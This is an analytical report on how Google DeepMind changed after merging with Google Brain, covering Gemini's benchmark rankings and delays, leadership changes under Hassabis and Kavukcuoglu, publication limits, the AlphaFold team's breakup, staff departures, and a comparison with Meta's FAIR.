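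In October 2024 Google moved the Gemini app's team into Google DeepMind. Pichai said this would get new models into the app faster and give researchers feedback from users sooner. Researchers no longer had to persuade another part of the firm to use their work in the app. Search, Android and Cloud still had their own managers, who decided how to use the model.

In December 2024, Pichai told staff that expanding the Gemini app would be Google's biggest focus for 2025 and that it had a gap to close, according to Fortune (2024). Josh Woodward took over the app in April 2025. Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* notes that he had overseen NotebookLM, a successful tool that turns documents into something like a podcast. He came from Google Labs, which develops experimental products and which he still runs. With Woodward in charge of the app, DeepMind's researchers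 did not have to learn to manage a consumer product by themselves, which the lab had tried to do with Streams.

Each earlier change had given Hassabis more to run, but in June 2025 Pichai promoted one of Hassabis's deputies. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, would become chief AI architect, a new post reporting directly to Pichai. He also moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

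Kavukcuoglu was given the task of building Gemini into products throughout the company, according to Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters report based on interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development. Four of them said that some DeepMind leaders lost influence over the following months while he became the central figure in deciding Gemini's direction. Even before the move, Google Cloud had dealt mainly with him rather than with Hassabis.

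### Catching up with OpenAI

Google announced the first Gemini models in December 2023. The largest, Ultra, scored 90.0 percent on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 86.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4. But Google had let Ultra reason through each question up to 32 times and combine the answers, while GPT-4 had answered once after seeing five examples. Ultra scored 83.7 percent when tested the same way as GPT-4, and GPT-4 scored 87.3 percent with Google's method. The two models were roughly equal on this test, nine months after OpenAI had released GPT-4.

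Gemini 1.5 Pro, announced in February 2024, had a clearer advantage because it could take in up to a million tokens at once, enough for several long books or a large body of code. That was about five times as many as the best rival product. By June 2025 Google had also caught up in general ability. Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025) placed an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro level with OpenAI's o3 at the top of its tests.

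It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from the merger. Google had already opened its Bard chatbot to the public a month earlier, and it was putting much more money and computing power into language models. Separate labs with the same resources might have caught up too. However, it probably helped that DeepMind and Google Research no longer trained separate large models.

### Leads that lasted weeks or months

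Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, combines the results of several tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. The company replaces the tests as models get better at them, so scores from different versions of the index can't be compared.

| Date | Index version | Google's best model | A leading rival | Google's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2025 | 3.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 73 | GPT-5.2, 73 (from December) | First, then joint first |
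| January 2026 | 4.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 48 | GPT-5.2, 50 | Third |
| February 2026 | 4.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57 | Claude Opus 4.6, 53 | First |
| 30 September 2026 | 4 series | Gemini 4 Argon, 53 | GPT-6 Astra, 53 | Among the top three labs |
| 27 October 2026 | 5 | Gemini 4 Argon, 50 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Sixth |
| 28 October 2026 | 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | First |
| 17 November 2026 | 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 60 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 62 | Third |
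| 18 November 2026 | 5 | Gemini 4 Neon, 61 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 62 | Third |

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it took the lead on Artificial Analysis's index of AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon drew level, according to Aigazine's *AI model index shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 leading*. Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests in January 2026, and the top scores fell from 73 to about 50. Gemini 3 Pro then ranked third, two points behind the leader, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in*.

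Google regained the lead in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the model led in six of ten categories and cost less than half as much to test as its rivals. By April it shared first place with one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model, and both companies then released stronger models.

Google announced its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, at its developer conference in May and promised it for June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and Nolan counted three missed deadlines. Meanwhile, Google kept releasing Flash models, which are smaller, faster and cheaper. In August the best of them trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) noted in September that Google had still not released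 Gemini 3.5 Pro.

Google released its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, to selected users on 30 September. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described it as Google DeepMind's first closed model above the Flash class in more than seven months. Argon scored 53 on the company's index, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leader in February, had fallen to 30. Much of that fall came from tests that Artificial Analysis had added for agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. On one agent test, Argon succeeded 57 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 4 percent.

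A change of tests can also change the ranking of models that have stayed the same. Argon and GPT-6 Astra were tied in September, but Argon was seven points behind when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index on 27 October. The next day Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place by one point (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Only selected users could try Carbon at first, so Argon was still the best Google model available to most people.

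Carbon led for less than three weeks. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which took third place. This was still the latest published ranking at the start of December. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) found Neon only one point better than Carbon, but about 17 percent cheaper per task and 40 percent faster.

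Other rankings put Google higher or lower. Carbon, Argon and Neon held the top three places in users' votes on Arena in late November, and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh (IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026)). But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. It called Neon an impressive improvement but "still overrated". Arena voters judge how good an answer looks, which is probably closer to what users of the Gemini app notice. A company that pays for an agent to write software cares more about whether the agent completes the job.

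Taken together, the rankings are good evidence that Google DeepMind can build frontier models, since it has returned to the top group every time it has fallen behind. Its rank on any single day is much weaker evidence, since Google went from sixth to first between 27 and 28 October.

### What Google's products use

The Gemini app grew quickly whether or not its model was in the lead. Google reported 400 million monthly users in May 2025, 650 million that October and 750 million in February 2026. By August 2026 the number was above 950 million. The app had added about 200 million users in the six months when Google's flagship model fell behind.

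One explanation is that most people ask a chatbot for things that several models do well, such as drafting a letter. Google can also promote the app on billions of Android phones and in its other products, which OpenAI and Anthropic can't do. But the lab's research also affected demand. Nano Banana, an image editor that Google DeepMind released in August 2025, brought many new people to the app. Monthly user counts combine people who open the app once with people who use it for hours every day, and Google doesn't publish a breakdown.

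Google's Search team uses DeepMind's Gemini model to write the summaries above many results, called AI Overviews, and to power a chatbot-like option called AI Mode. Google said that AI Overviews had 2 billion monthly users by mid-2025. That figure doesn't show how many people wanted the summaries, because Google displays them whether or not users ask for them.

Gemini 3 reached Search much faster than BERT had. BERT took about a year after publication, whereas Google put Gemini 3 into Search's AI Mode on the day it released the model, at first for paying subscribers. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports that the model was also available in the Gemini app, AI Overviews, two of Google's services for developers and businesses, and Antigravity, its tool for programming with AI agents. Before 2023, almost every product that used DeepMind's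 work had needed a separate engineering project.

Google Cloud sells other companies access to Gemini. In February 2026, Google said these customers were processing more than 10 billion tokens a minute through direct connections to its models. Cloud's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 82 percent higher than a year earlier, according to *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026). That would put Cloud's revenue at about $25 billion, out of $120 billion for Alphabet as a whole.

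Only part of Cloud's growth comes from Gemini. Cloud also rents out storage, ordinary computing and Google's AI chips. Anthropic is one of the largest customers for the chips, so Cloud could grow quickly because a competitor's model was doing well. Alphabet doesn't report Gemini's revenue separately, and even Alphabet would find it difficult to tell how much of Search's advertising income depends on the summaries.

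A sale to an outside company is better evidence of Gemini's value, because the buyer could have chosen a competitor's model. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini would be the basis for the next generation of Apple's AI models. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Apple also considered OpenAI and Anthropic before choosing DeepMind's work, whereas none of Google's product groups has had to choose among competing suppliers.

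Google could in principle have bought a model from a rival, as Apple did, but it would then have depended on a direct competitor for the technology that increasingly answers people's searches. DeepMind is valuable to Google partly because it avoids this dependence, even when a rival's model is better.

Costs have grown along with use. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion, much of it for AI. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after such spending, was −$9.1 billion, the second negative quarter in a row (虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026)). Alphabet published these results on the day Carbon took first place, but investors evidently cared more about money than about the ranking. The shares fell by more than 10 percent at one point in after-hours trading, partly because advertising revenue was about $1.4 billion lower than analysts had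 expected.

Google's use of the lab's work has clearly increased, but Alphabet's published figures don't show whether Gemini earns more than it costs.

### Why the flagship model was late

People inside Google gave reporters several reasons for the 2026 delays. Most spoke anonymously, and some had lost influence or resources in the reorganisations, so they may have had grievances. Google declined to comment on several of their claims to Reuters, but a spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to improve in coding and agents.

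Two of Cai's sources said a chip shortage and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left too few resources for areas such as coding. Google needs its tensor processing units to train new models, run existing ones in its products and serve cloud customers. DeepMind and Google Cloud had been competing for the chips, and Pichai told investors in July that Google would keep building more capacity.

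A successful model makes this problem worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google has 100 units of computing power and uses 40 to run Gemini in its products, 30 for cloud customers and 30 to train the next model. If product use grows by half and Google has to honour its cloud contracts, only 10 units remain for training. DeepMind's earlier research rarely had this effect, because few of its results needed much computing power once in use.

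A shortage of chips can't be the whole explanation, though. Anthropic and OpenAI were also short of chips and had to serve customers, and Google fell behind Anthropic even though Anthropic trains its models partly on chips rented from Google. How Google divided its chips probably mattered more than how many it had, so the disagreements among project leaders are a more convincing cause.

Several of the people who spoke to Reuters also said that Google's bureaucracy made it slower to release models than smaller rivals. But Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that this handicap isn't permanent. It did so partly by giving new models to selected users first, so it could announce them before they were ready for everyone.

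According to an engineer quoted by Nolan, the neglect of coding began in the summer of 2025. Google was then preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals worked on coding and agents. Coding tools turned out to be useful for much more than programming, because an agent that can write and run code can also organise files or analyse a spreadsheet. Albergotti estimated that by August 2026 Google's models were roughly six months behind on coding.

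Yet in February 2026, half a year after the supposed mistake, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first in the index's agentic coding category. Either the neglect was less serious than the engineer thought, or the tests of the time were too easy to reveal it. The model's score of about 4 percent on a harder test in September suggests that the earlier tests were too easy.

If the engineer is right, the lab's closeness to Google's products was part of the problem. Chat and search traffic mattered most to Google's existing business, while coding agents were a new market where it had little to protect. A lab that takes its priorities from product groups can also adopt their focus on current customers.

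Google caught up on coding faster than it had on chatbots. By mid-November, Neon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, while Anthropic's best models scored 58. The lab is therefore unlikely to have lost the ability to do the work. It had started late, but it caught up within months once its leaders made coding a priority.

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, helped set that priority. He holds no executive title, but in April 2026 he told hundreds of employees that the lab had to move faster, according to Cai. He also pushed Google to put resources into recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. When Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, it said that long-running AI agents had helped evaluate and refine the model (Fortune).

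### Did Hassabis choose to leave?

On 5 August 2026 Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu would run the unit as a senior vice president. Dean and Vinyals left the same day to start a company, and Alphabet's shares fell 4 percent.

According to Google, Hassabis had chosen to spend his time on science and the wider effects of AI. In his message, he wrote that he was handing over day-to-day work so that he could "focus on the big picture". He also planned to spend more time on Isomorphic Labs. Two people familiar with his thinking supported this account in Albergotti's report for Semafor. They said that he had been passing his duties to Kavukcuoglu for about a year, that nobody had forced him out, and that he had struggled to find satisfaction in being a technology executive.

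Other reports agree that the handover was gradual. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argued that the announcement meant little because Kavukcuoglu already ran the lab day to day. Two of Cai's sources said Hassabis, whom the merger had put in charge of Gemini, had left its management to his deputies shortly after getting the project started in 2023.

Reuters and many of the lab's staff saw the change as a loss of independence. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Mountain View. They also thought replacing a chief executive with a senior vice president meant Google was partly absorbing the lab, and one called it a "small step" in a continuing trend. At a meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams would move from the lab into Google's corporate structure and that everyday work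 would stay the same.

Google disputed the engineers' interpretation. A spokesperson told Nolan that the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would remain in London. Google also told Axios that Hassabis's move and Dean's departure were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*).

Google and Semafor mostly explain why Hassabis left the job, while the engineers describe what happened to it afterwards. Hassabis could have been glad to give up management even if the lab became less independent as a result. People who know his thinking are the best source on his motives, though they may want to protect his reputation. The organisational changes are stronger evidence about the lab's independence than anyone's opinion. The person with the final say now works at Google's headquarters and answers only to Google's chief executive.

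The change in title matters less than it seems to, because Hassabis also reported to Pichai and Google had owned the lab outright since 2014. Hassabis, a founder with a Nobel Prize, could probably resist Google more effectively than his successor can, but that advantage came from his reputation, so his successor would have lacked it under any title.

According to Cai's summary of a 2025 Reuters investigation, Hassabis had sometimes used that strength to oppose efforts that could have brought Alphabet new revenue or improved its position in the AI race. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business or focused too much on long-term science.

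There is some evidence for both sides. Under Hassabis, the Gemini app grew to more than 950 million users and the lab's model reached Search, so he can't have opposed commercial work in general, though he may have resisted particular projects. Even if he did, those projects may not have been worth doing, and a lab has little freedom left if its leader never refuses a request for a product. Cai's sources describe Kavukcuoglu as more attuned to commercial needs, and senior managers at Google Cloud expected his promotion to ease their disputes with the lab over chips.

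Those disputes suggest that DeepMind lost independence because its work had become so important to Google, and that personalities had little to do with it. When DeepMind worked on games, Google could leave it alone because few other teams depended on its decisions. Gemini's training schedule now affects Search, phones and cloud customers, all of which compete with the lab for the same chips, so someone above the lab has to settle the conflicts.

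DeepMind had suffered a larger loss of control before August. The terms of its 2014 sale ruled out military use of its research. But in February 2025 Google dropped a public promise not to build AI for weapons, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider (Nolan). The founders could have objected to such a deal under the 2014 terms, but by 2026 Gemini was a Google product and the company decided who could buy it.

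The leadership change also explains little of Google's recovery in the autumn. The company said it had begun training Gemini 4 before Hassabis stepped aside, and Argon appeared only eight weeks later. Kavukcuoglu may still deserve credit, since he had overseen model development for more than a year. He had also been at DeepMind for 13 years and had started its deep-learning team. Google gave control of its most important AI product to someone who had spent most of his career as a researcher in the lab, so headquarters did not simply replace the lab's people with its own.

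## What happened to DeepMind's long-horizon research and the people who did it?

DeepMind became much more useful to Google after 2023, but its researchers lost some of their freedom to publish, and several of the best known left. The lab also broke up the team behind AlphaFold, its most celebrated project. It still does long-horizon research, and some of that work has grown, so it is hard to judge from the departures alone how much the lab lost by becoming commercially relevant.

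### Stricter rules on publishing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former staff told the newspaper about a tougher internal review and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The lab also delayed by six months some papers about generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) that it considered strategically sensitive.

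Some of the restrictions seem to have protected Google's reputation more than its methods. Researchers said the lab had held back work in which Google's models performed worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer paper now.

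DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing research. It said it was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to research outside the company (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

A six-month delay can be valuable to Google, because the best AI model of one season is often well behind by the next. The new rules would probably delay a paper like the one on JEST, a way of choosing training data that the lab presented at a conference in December 2024. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that JEST needed up to 13 times fewer rounds of training and a tenth of the computation of earlier methods, and any competitor could use it to train models more cheaply.

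Other scientists eventually get a delayed paper, but they may never see an unflattering result that the lab suppresses. They may then waste time repeating the work or trust a model more than they should.

### Does the lab publish less?

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They split credit for each paper among the institutions where its authors worked. Their combined count for Google and DeepMind fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. No other institution had such a large decline, apart from Meta, whose papers they covered less completely.

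Strauss and colleagues suggest two causes for the decline. The lab may have withheld papers from competitors, and it had become responsible for Gemini. The decline came before the Financial Times reported the new rules but after Dean told his staff in early 2023 to hold off sharing their work.

However, the number of papers from Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also fell that year. The universities had no product to protect, and generative AI was attracting more researchers, so part of the fall may come from papers missing from the database. The search also covered only papers with terms such as "language model" or "transformer" in the title or abstract, so it would miss most changes in robotics or nuclear fusion research.

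Even with the decline, Google and DeepMind published far more than their main rivals. Strauss and colleagues credited them with 969 papers over the whole period, compared with 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. The papers' subjects also show little sign of secrecy, since 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with sensitive matters such as misinformation, medical uses or false answers, compared with 6 percent of universities' papers.

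Google had more than 125 papers at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025 and more than 95 in 2026, according to Google Research's *Google at ICLR 2025* (2025) and *Google at ICLR 2026* (2026). Over the same period, the number of papers the conference accepted rose from 3,704 to 5,357, according to ICLR (2026). Google's share therefore fell from about 3.4 percent to 1.8 percent, mostly because the conference grew.

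At NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, the trend is unclear because Google changed what it counted. In 2024, DeepMind reported more than 100 papers, and Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2024* (2024) reported more than 120 for its own unit. Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) reports more than 175 for the whole company. Google's total fell by about a fifth if the two units shared no papers in 2024, but it did not fall if they shared about 45.

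These counts also cover all of Google, so they could hide a fall at DeepMind, and they give a minor paper the same weight as the transformer paper. In 2022 DeepMind produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures from the search company Zeta Alpha, reported by Sifted. Holding back a few of the most important papers could greatly reduce that percentage while hardly changing the total number of papers.

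### The end of the AlphaFold team

On 29 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had disbanded the AlphaFold team. Most of the original authors had changed jobs within Alphabet during the previous year, and almost a quarter of the lab's full-time authors had left, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. DeepMind confirmed the internal moves. Some of the researchers now work on projects built around Gemini, others work on enzyme design, fusion or genomics, and another group went to Isomorphic Labs.

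Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's AI for Science team, said that the lab had concentrated for nine years on "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal, but that this strategy had now "evolved". The lab was also building Gemini-based systems to help scientists with many kinds of problem and eventually to automate parts of their work.

The new approach has a commercial advantage because a general research assistant can serve many more customers than a program that predicts protein shapes. Google already sells AlphaEvolve this way. But the approach makes the lab's science depend on Gemini and favours problems that a language model can help with.

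The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* concluded that the lab was abandoning the pursuit of long-term breakthroughs through dedicated teams. Its strongest evidence is what happened to John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis. Early in 2026 Jumper and his colleague Jonas Adler moved to "Code Strike", a Google team trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding. In June Jumper announced he was leaving for Anthropic, and Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, followed. Jumper may have chosen the coding work himself, but the move left one of the lab's most successful scientists fixing a commercial weakness instead of working on a new scientific problem.

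Scientists outside the company were less worried. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* interviewed John Moult, a co-founder of the contest that AlphaFold 2 won in 2020. Moult thought DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success, passed it and moved on. Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose work helped lead to AlphaFold, said she would have done the same.

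Important problems remain, such as predicting how a protein changes shape as it works. Moult doubted that the breakup would slow progress on them much, because other groups have built their own versions of AlphaFold. The public database and prediction server also remain available.

A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. If so, those moves came before Google's Gemini delays in 2026 and were not a response to them. DeepMind also said the moves reflected its changing scientific priorities, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026).

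Closing a finished project is weak evidence that a lab has given up long-horizon research. The researchers' next projects are better evidence. Fusion and genomics research can take as long to produce results as protein folding did, while work on Gemini's coding is meant to produce them within months. DeepMind has not published how many people moved to each of these areas.

### Who joined and who left

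The best data on the lab's staff come from Zeki Data, a British company that analysed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. Nolan reported the results.

| Measure | DeepMind | Other labs |
|---|---|---|
| Hires for each departure | About 12 in the second quarter of 2023, about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | Meta 3, OpenAI 5.7, Anthropic 22 (2025) |
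| Share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 49% in 2022–23, 18.6% in 2025–26 | – |
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 | 27% | OpenAI 97%, Anthropic 152% |
| Authors of the AlphaFold 2 paper who have left | 13 of 29 | – |

DeepMind was still growing, hiring about two people for every one who left. But it had lost its dominance in Europe, where Anthropic and the French company Mistral gained the most from its declining share. Hurd, Zeki's founder, also named Microsoft and Meta among the companies taking researchers DeepMind might once have hired.

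Zeki's figures rely on public profiles, which can be out of date, and Zeki acknowledges that its total may be too low. The total excludes managers and executives, so it leaves out some of the senior people whose departures made news. Zeki compiled the data when the third quarter of 2026 was only about two-thirds over.

The starting point may also be unusual, because DeepMind merged with Google Brain in the second quarter of 2023. If Zeki counted Brain's researchers as new arrivals, the merger would have inflated the lab's growth and made the ratio of 12 to 1 much higher than normal hiring would produce.

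DeepMind's share of European hires could fall from 49 percent to 18.6 percent without the lab hiring fewer people. This would happen if it hired 490 of the 1,000 researchers who joined AI companies in the region in the earlier period, and 490 of about 2,630 in the later one. The fall shows that researchers have more employers to choose from, which would have weakened DeepMind's position even if Google had never asked it to build a product.

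Zeki also reported a net loss of expertise in language models and related systems. These were the specialities of 19.2 percent of the people who left in the previous year, but only 15.6 percent of those who joined. These percentages do not mean that the lab lost specialists overall, because it hired two people for every one who left. For every 100 departures, about 19 specialists would leave and about 31 would join. The lab could still be worse off if the specialists who left were more experienced than those who joined.

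AlphaFold 2 lost 13 of its 29 authors in the five years after it was published, which is equivalent to a steady loss of about 11 percent a year. That total, 45 percent, is much higher than the Financial Times' figure of almost a quarter. The newspaper looked at full-time DeepMind authors on more than one AlphaFold paper, and Zeki may have counted people who moved to Isomorphic Labs as having left.

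### Why did they leave?

Several of the researchers who left had led the lab's best-known work.

| Researchers | Earlier work | Left | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ioannis Antonoglou and Misha Laskin | AlphaGo (Antonoglou) | 2024 | Founded Reflection AI |
| David Silver | AlphaGo and AlphaZero | 2026 | Founded Ineffable Intelligence |
| Noam Shazeer | The transformer and Gemini | June 2026 | OpenAI |
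| John Jumper | AlphaFold | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le | Google's computing systems, language models and Gemini | August 2026 | Founded Discovery Loop |

Dean, Ghemawat and Shazeer made their names at Google and were never part of the independent London lab, so their departures are not evidence that changes to DeepMind's research culture drove people away. Silver and Jumper are better examples. Silver had been at DeepMind for nearly 13 years, and his new company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

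Five current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures: rivals were offering large amounts of cash or shares, morale was low, and people were frustrated that Google was behind. A former engineer said that anyone who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

Hurd linked the departures to the publication rules because the two happened at around the same time. This is plausible, since Stern found that scientists accept lower pay in return for freedom to publish. Nolan reported that Google offered some staff large bonuses and share awards to stay, but Google would have had to do this anyway to match its competitors.

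Where people went after leaving suggests that publishing was not the main concern for most of them. Of those who left in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. All three build commercial AI models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had published far fewer papers than Google. Someone who mainly wanted to publish would have had more reason to join a university.

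Money explains these choices better. Anthropic and OpenAI could offer shares that might rise sharply when the companies went public. If a company's value tripled after its listing, a researcher's $2 million in shares would be worth $6 million. Alphabet is already one of the world's most valuable companies, so its shares are much less likely to triple quickly. Google can make up for this only by paying more at the start.

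Frustration with Google's position probably mattered too, especially in 2026. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people were burning out. The engineer had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office, but described Sergey Brin as closely involved. A Google spokesperson replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California. The spokesperson added that people often moved between technology firms, and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work.

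If people left mainly because Google was behind, departures should have slowed after Gemini returned to the top group in the autumn of 2026. They should have slowed less if people left because of pay or lost freedom. Zeki's data end too early to show how much departures slowed, if at all.

Freedom seems to motivate senior scientists who start companies more than money does, though the money also attracts them. Dean told The New York Times that leaving a public company would let his team make decisions that might not be in its purest financial interest, according to Fortune (2026). Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, which means its legal purpose includes benefiting society as well as making a profit. It aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering.

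Alphabet kept some connection with that research. Pichai and Hassabis presented the departure as something Google supported. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply it with cloud computing, and the two companies plan to work together on software for machine-learning research. Alphabet could therefore gain from discoveries made in research it no longer manages, much as large companies in Arora and colleagues' model come to work with start-ups instead of running a lab. But it would have to share the benefit with other investors, and its rivals may be able to buy what Discovery Loop produces.

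### How much say researchers have

The dispute over Google's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon gives some idea of how much influence staff have over decisions about their work. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, spent months arguing his case inside the company and tried to win Dean's support. He resigned in June, citing the agreement. Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, publicly called the contract's limits "meaningless weasel words".

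In May a group of DeepMind employees in London began campaigning for union recognition, which Nolan described as the first formal attempt of its kind at a frontier AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides then disagreed about which employees the union should represent.

Researchers could still criticise Google openly, but they could not stop the agreement. The agreement covered how customers could use a product, so it doesn't show that researchers had lost control over what they studied. But it may have encouraged some people to join Anthropic, which refused to drop its own limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

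### The long-horizon research that continues

Zeki found that DeepMind was gaining expertise in robotics and other AI that controls physical machines, and in machine learning for science. Google already has products that can use a better language model, but robots and new scientific methods will mostly take longer to pay off. The lab also opened a research office in Singapore in November 2025. These gains are evidence against the claim that Gemini has displaced everything else, although Google might expect robotics to become its next large business.

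Some of the lab's published work also has no obvious use in a product. At the 2024 NeurIPS conference, it presented a faster way to simulate hundreds of falling shoes and a theoretical method for measuring whether an AI system is pursuing a goal. Such simulations could eventually help train robots, but they would do little to improve the Gemini app that year.

Hassabis wrote in his August 2026 message to staff that DeepMind's "fundamental and scientific research continues to lead the world", but he had an obvious reason to be positive. The continuing work on fusion, genomics and weather is better evidence, because it uses people and computing power that Google could have assigned to Gemini.

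Google's promise that DeepMind will keep its research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu is difficult to check, and it doesn't specify who in the lab would have that autonomy. DeepMind's managers could be free to set its research priorities and still assign most of the staff to Gemini. A researcher who wants to spend five years on an unfashionable problem needs enough computing power and a manager who will protect the project. Google doesn't publish what share of the lab's computing goes to work outside Gemini, or how that share has changed since 2023. Those figures would better indicate the state of the lab's long-horizon research than the number of famous people who have left.

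## How have the research labs of Meta, Microsoft and other firms fared?

Google is unusual because it put its flagship research lab in charge of its main AI models. Meta and Microsoft set up new groups to build theirs, and Alibaba moved researchers from its academy to its cloud business. At all three firms, the older lab lost influence to the people who build the models.

| Lab | Opened | Original purpose | Who paid | Who builds the main AI models in late 2026 |
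|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research | 1991 | Basic computer science and ideas for future products | Microsoft's headquarters | Microsoft AI, a separate group, and OpenAI |
| DeepMind | 2010 | Work out intelligence, then apply it | Investors, then Alphabet | Google DeepMind |
| FAIR | 2013 | Open research on AI | Meta's headquarters | Meta Superintelligence Labs, mainly a newer team |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Non-profit AI research | Donors, then investors and customers | The lab itself |
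| DAMO Academy | 2017 | Long-term research in several technologies | Alibaba's headquarters | The Qwen team, which began in the cloud business |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Research on safe AI | Investors and customers | The lab itself |

### Meta's FAIR and the first Llama

Facebook, now Meta, opened its AI research lab, FAIR, in December 2013. It hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who had pioneered neural networks for recognising images, to run the lab. FAIR never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence, and LeCun avoided even the term artificial general intelligence, according to Fortune (2025). His researchers could publish their results and release their code. From 2015 a separate Applied Machine Learning group worked on putting AI research into products.

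FAIR's most widely used result is PyTorch, software released in 2017 that other researchers use to build and train neural networks. Programmers found it easier to experiment with than TensorFlow, Google Brain's equivalent. Facebook said in 2018 that it was using PyTorch technology for about 6 billion translations a day. OpenAI adopted PyTorch in 2020, and Meta still relies on it. When Meta released a free version of one of its models in October 2026, it told developers to customise the model with PyTorch (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026)).

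PyTorch is a large spillover that cost Meta little. Meta earns its money from advertising, not from selling programming tools, so a rival that used PyTorch took no customers from it. Outside programmers also improved the software for free. This fits what Arora and colleagues found about use by close competitors.

In February 2023 FAIR released LLaMA, language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. FAIR went further than DeepMind had with Chinchilla and trained small models on even more text, which meant they took little computing power to run. The version with 13 billion parameters did better on most tests than GPT-3, which was 13 times larger. FAIR meant to share the models only with approved researchers, but someone leaked them within days, and programmers outside Meta began to build on them.

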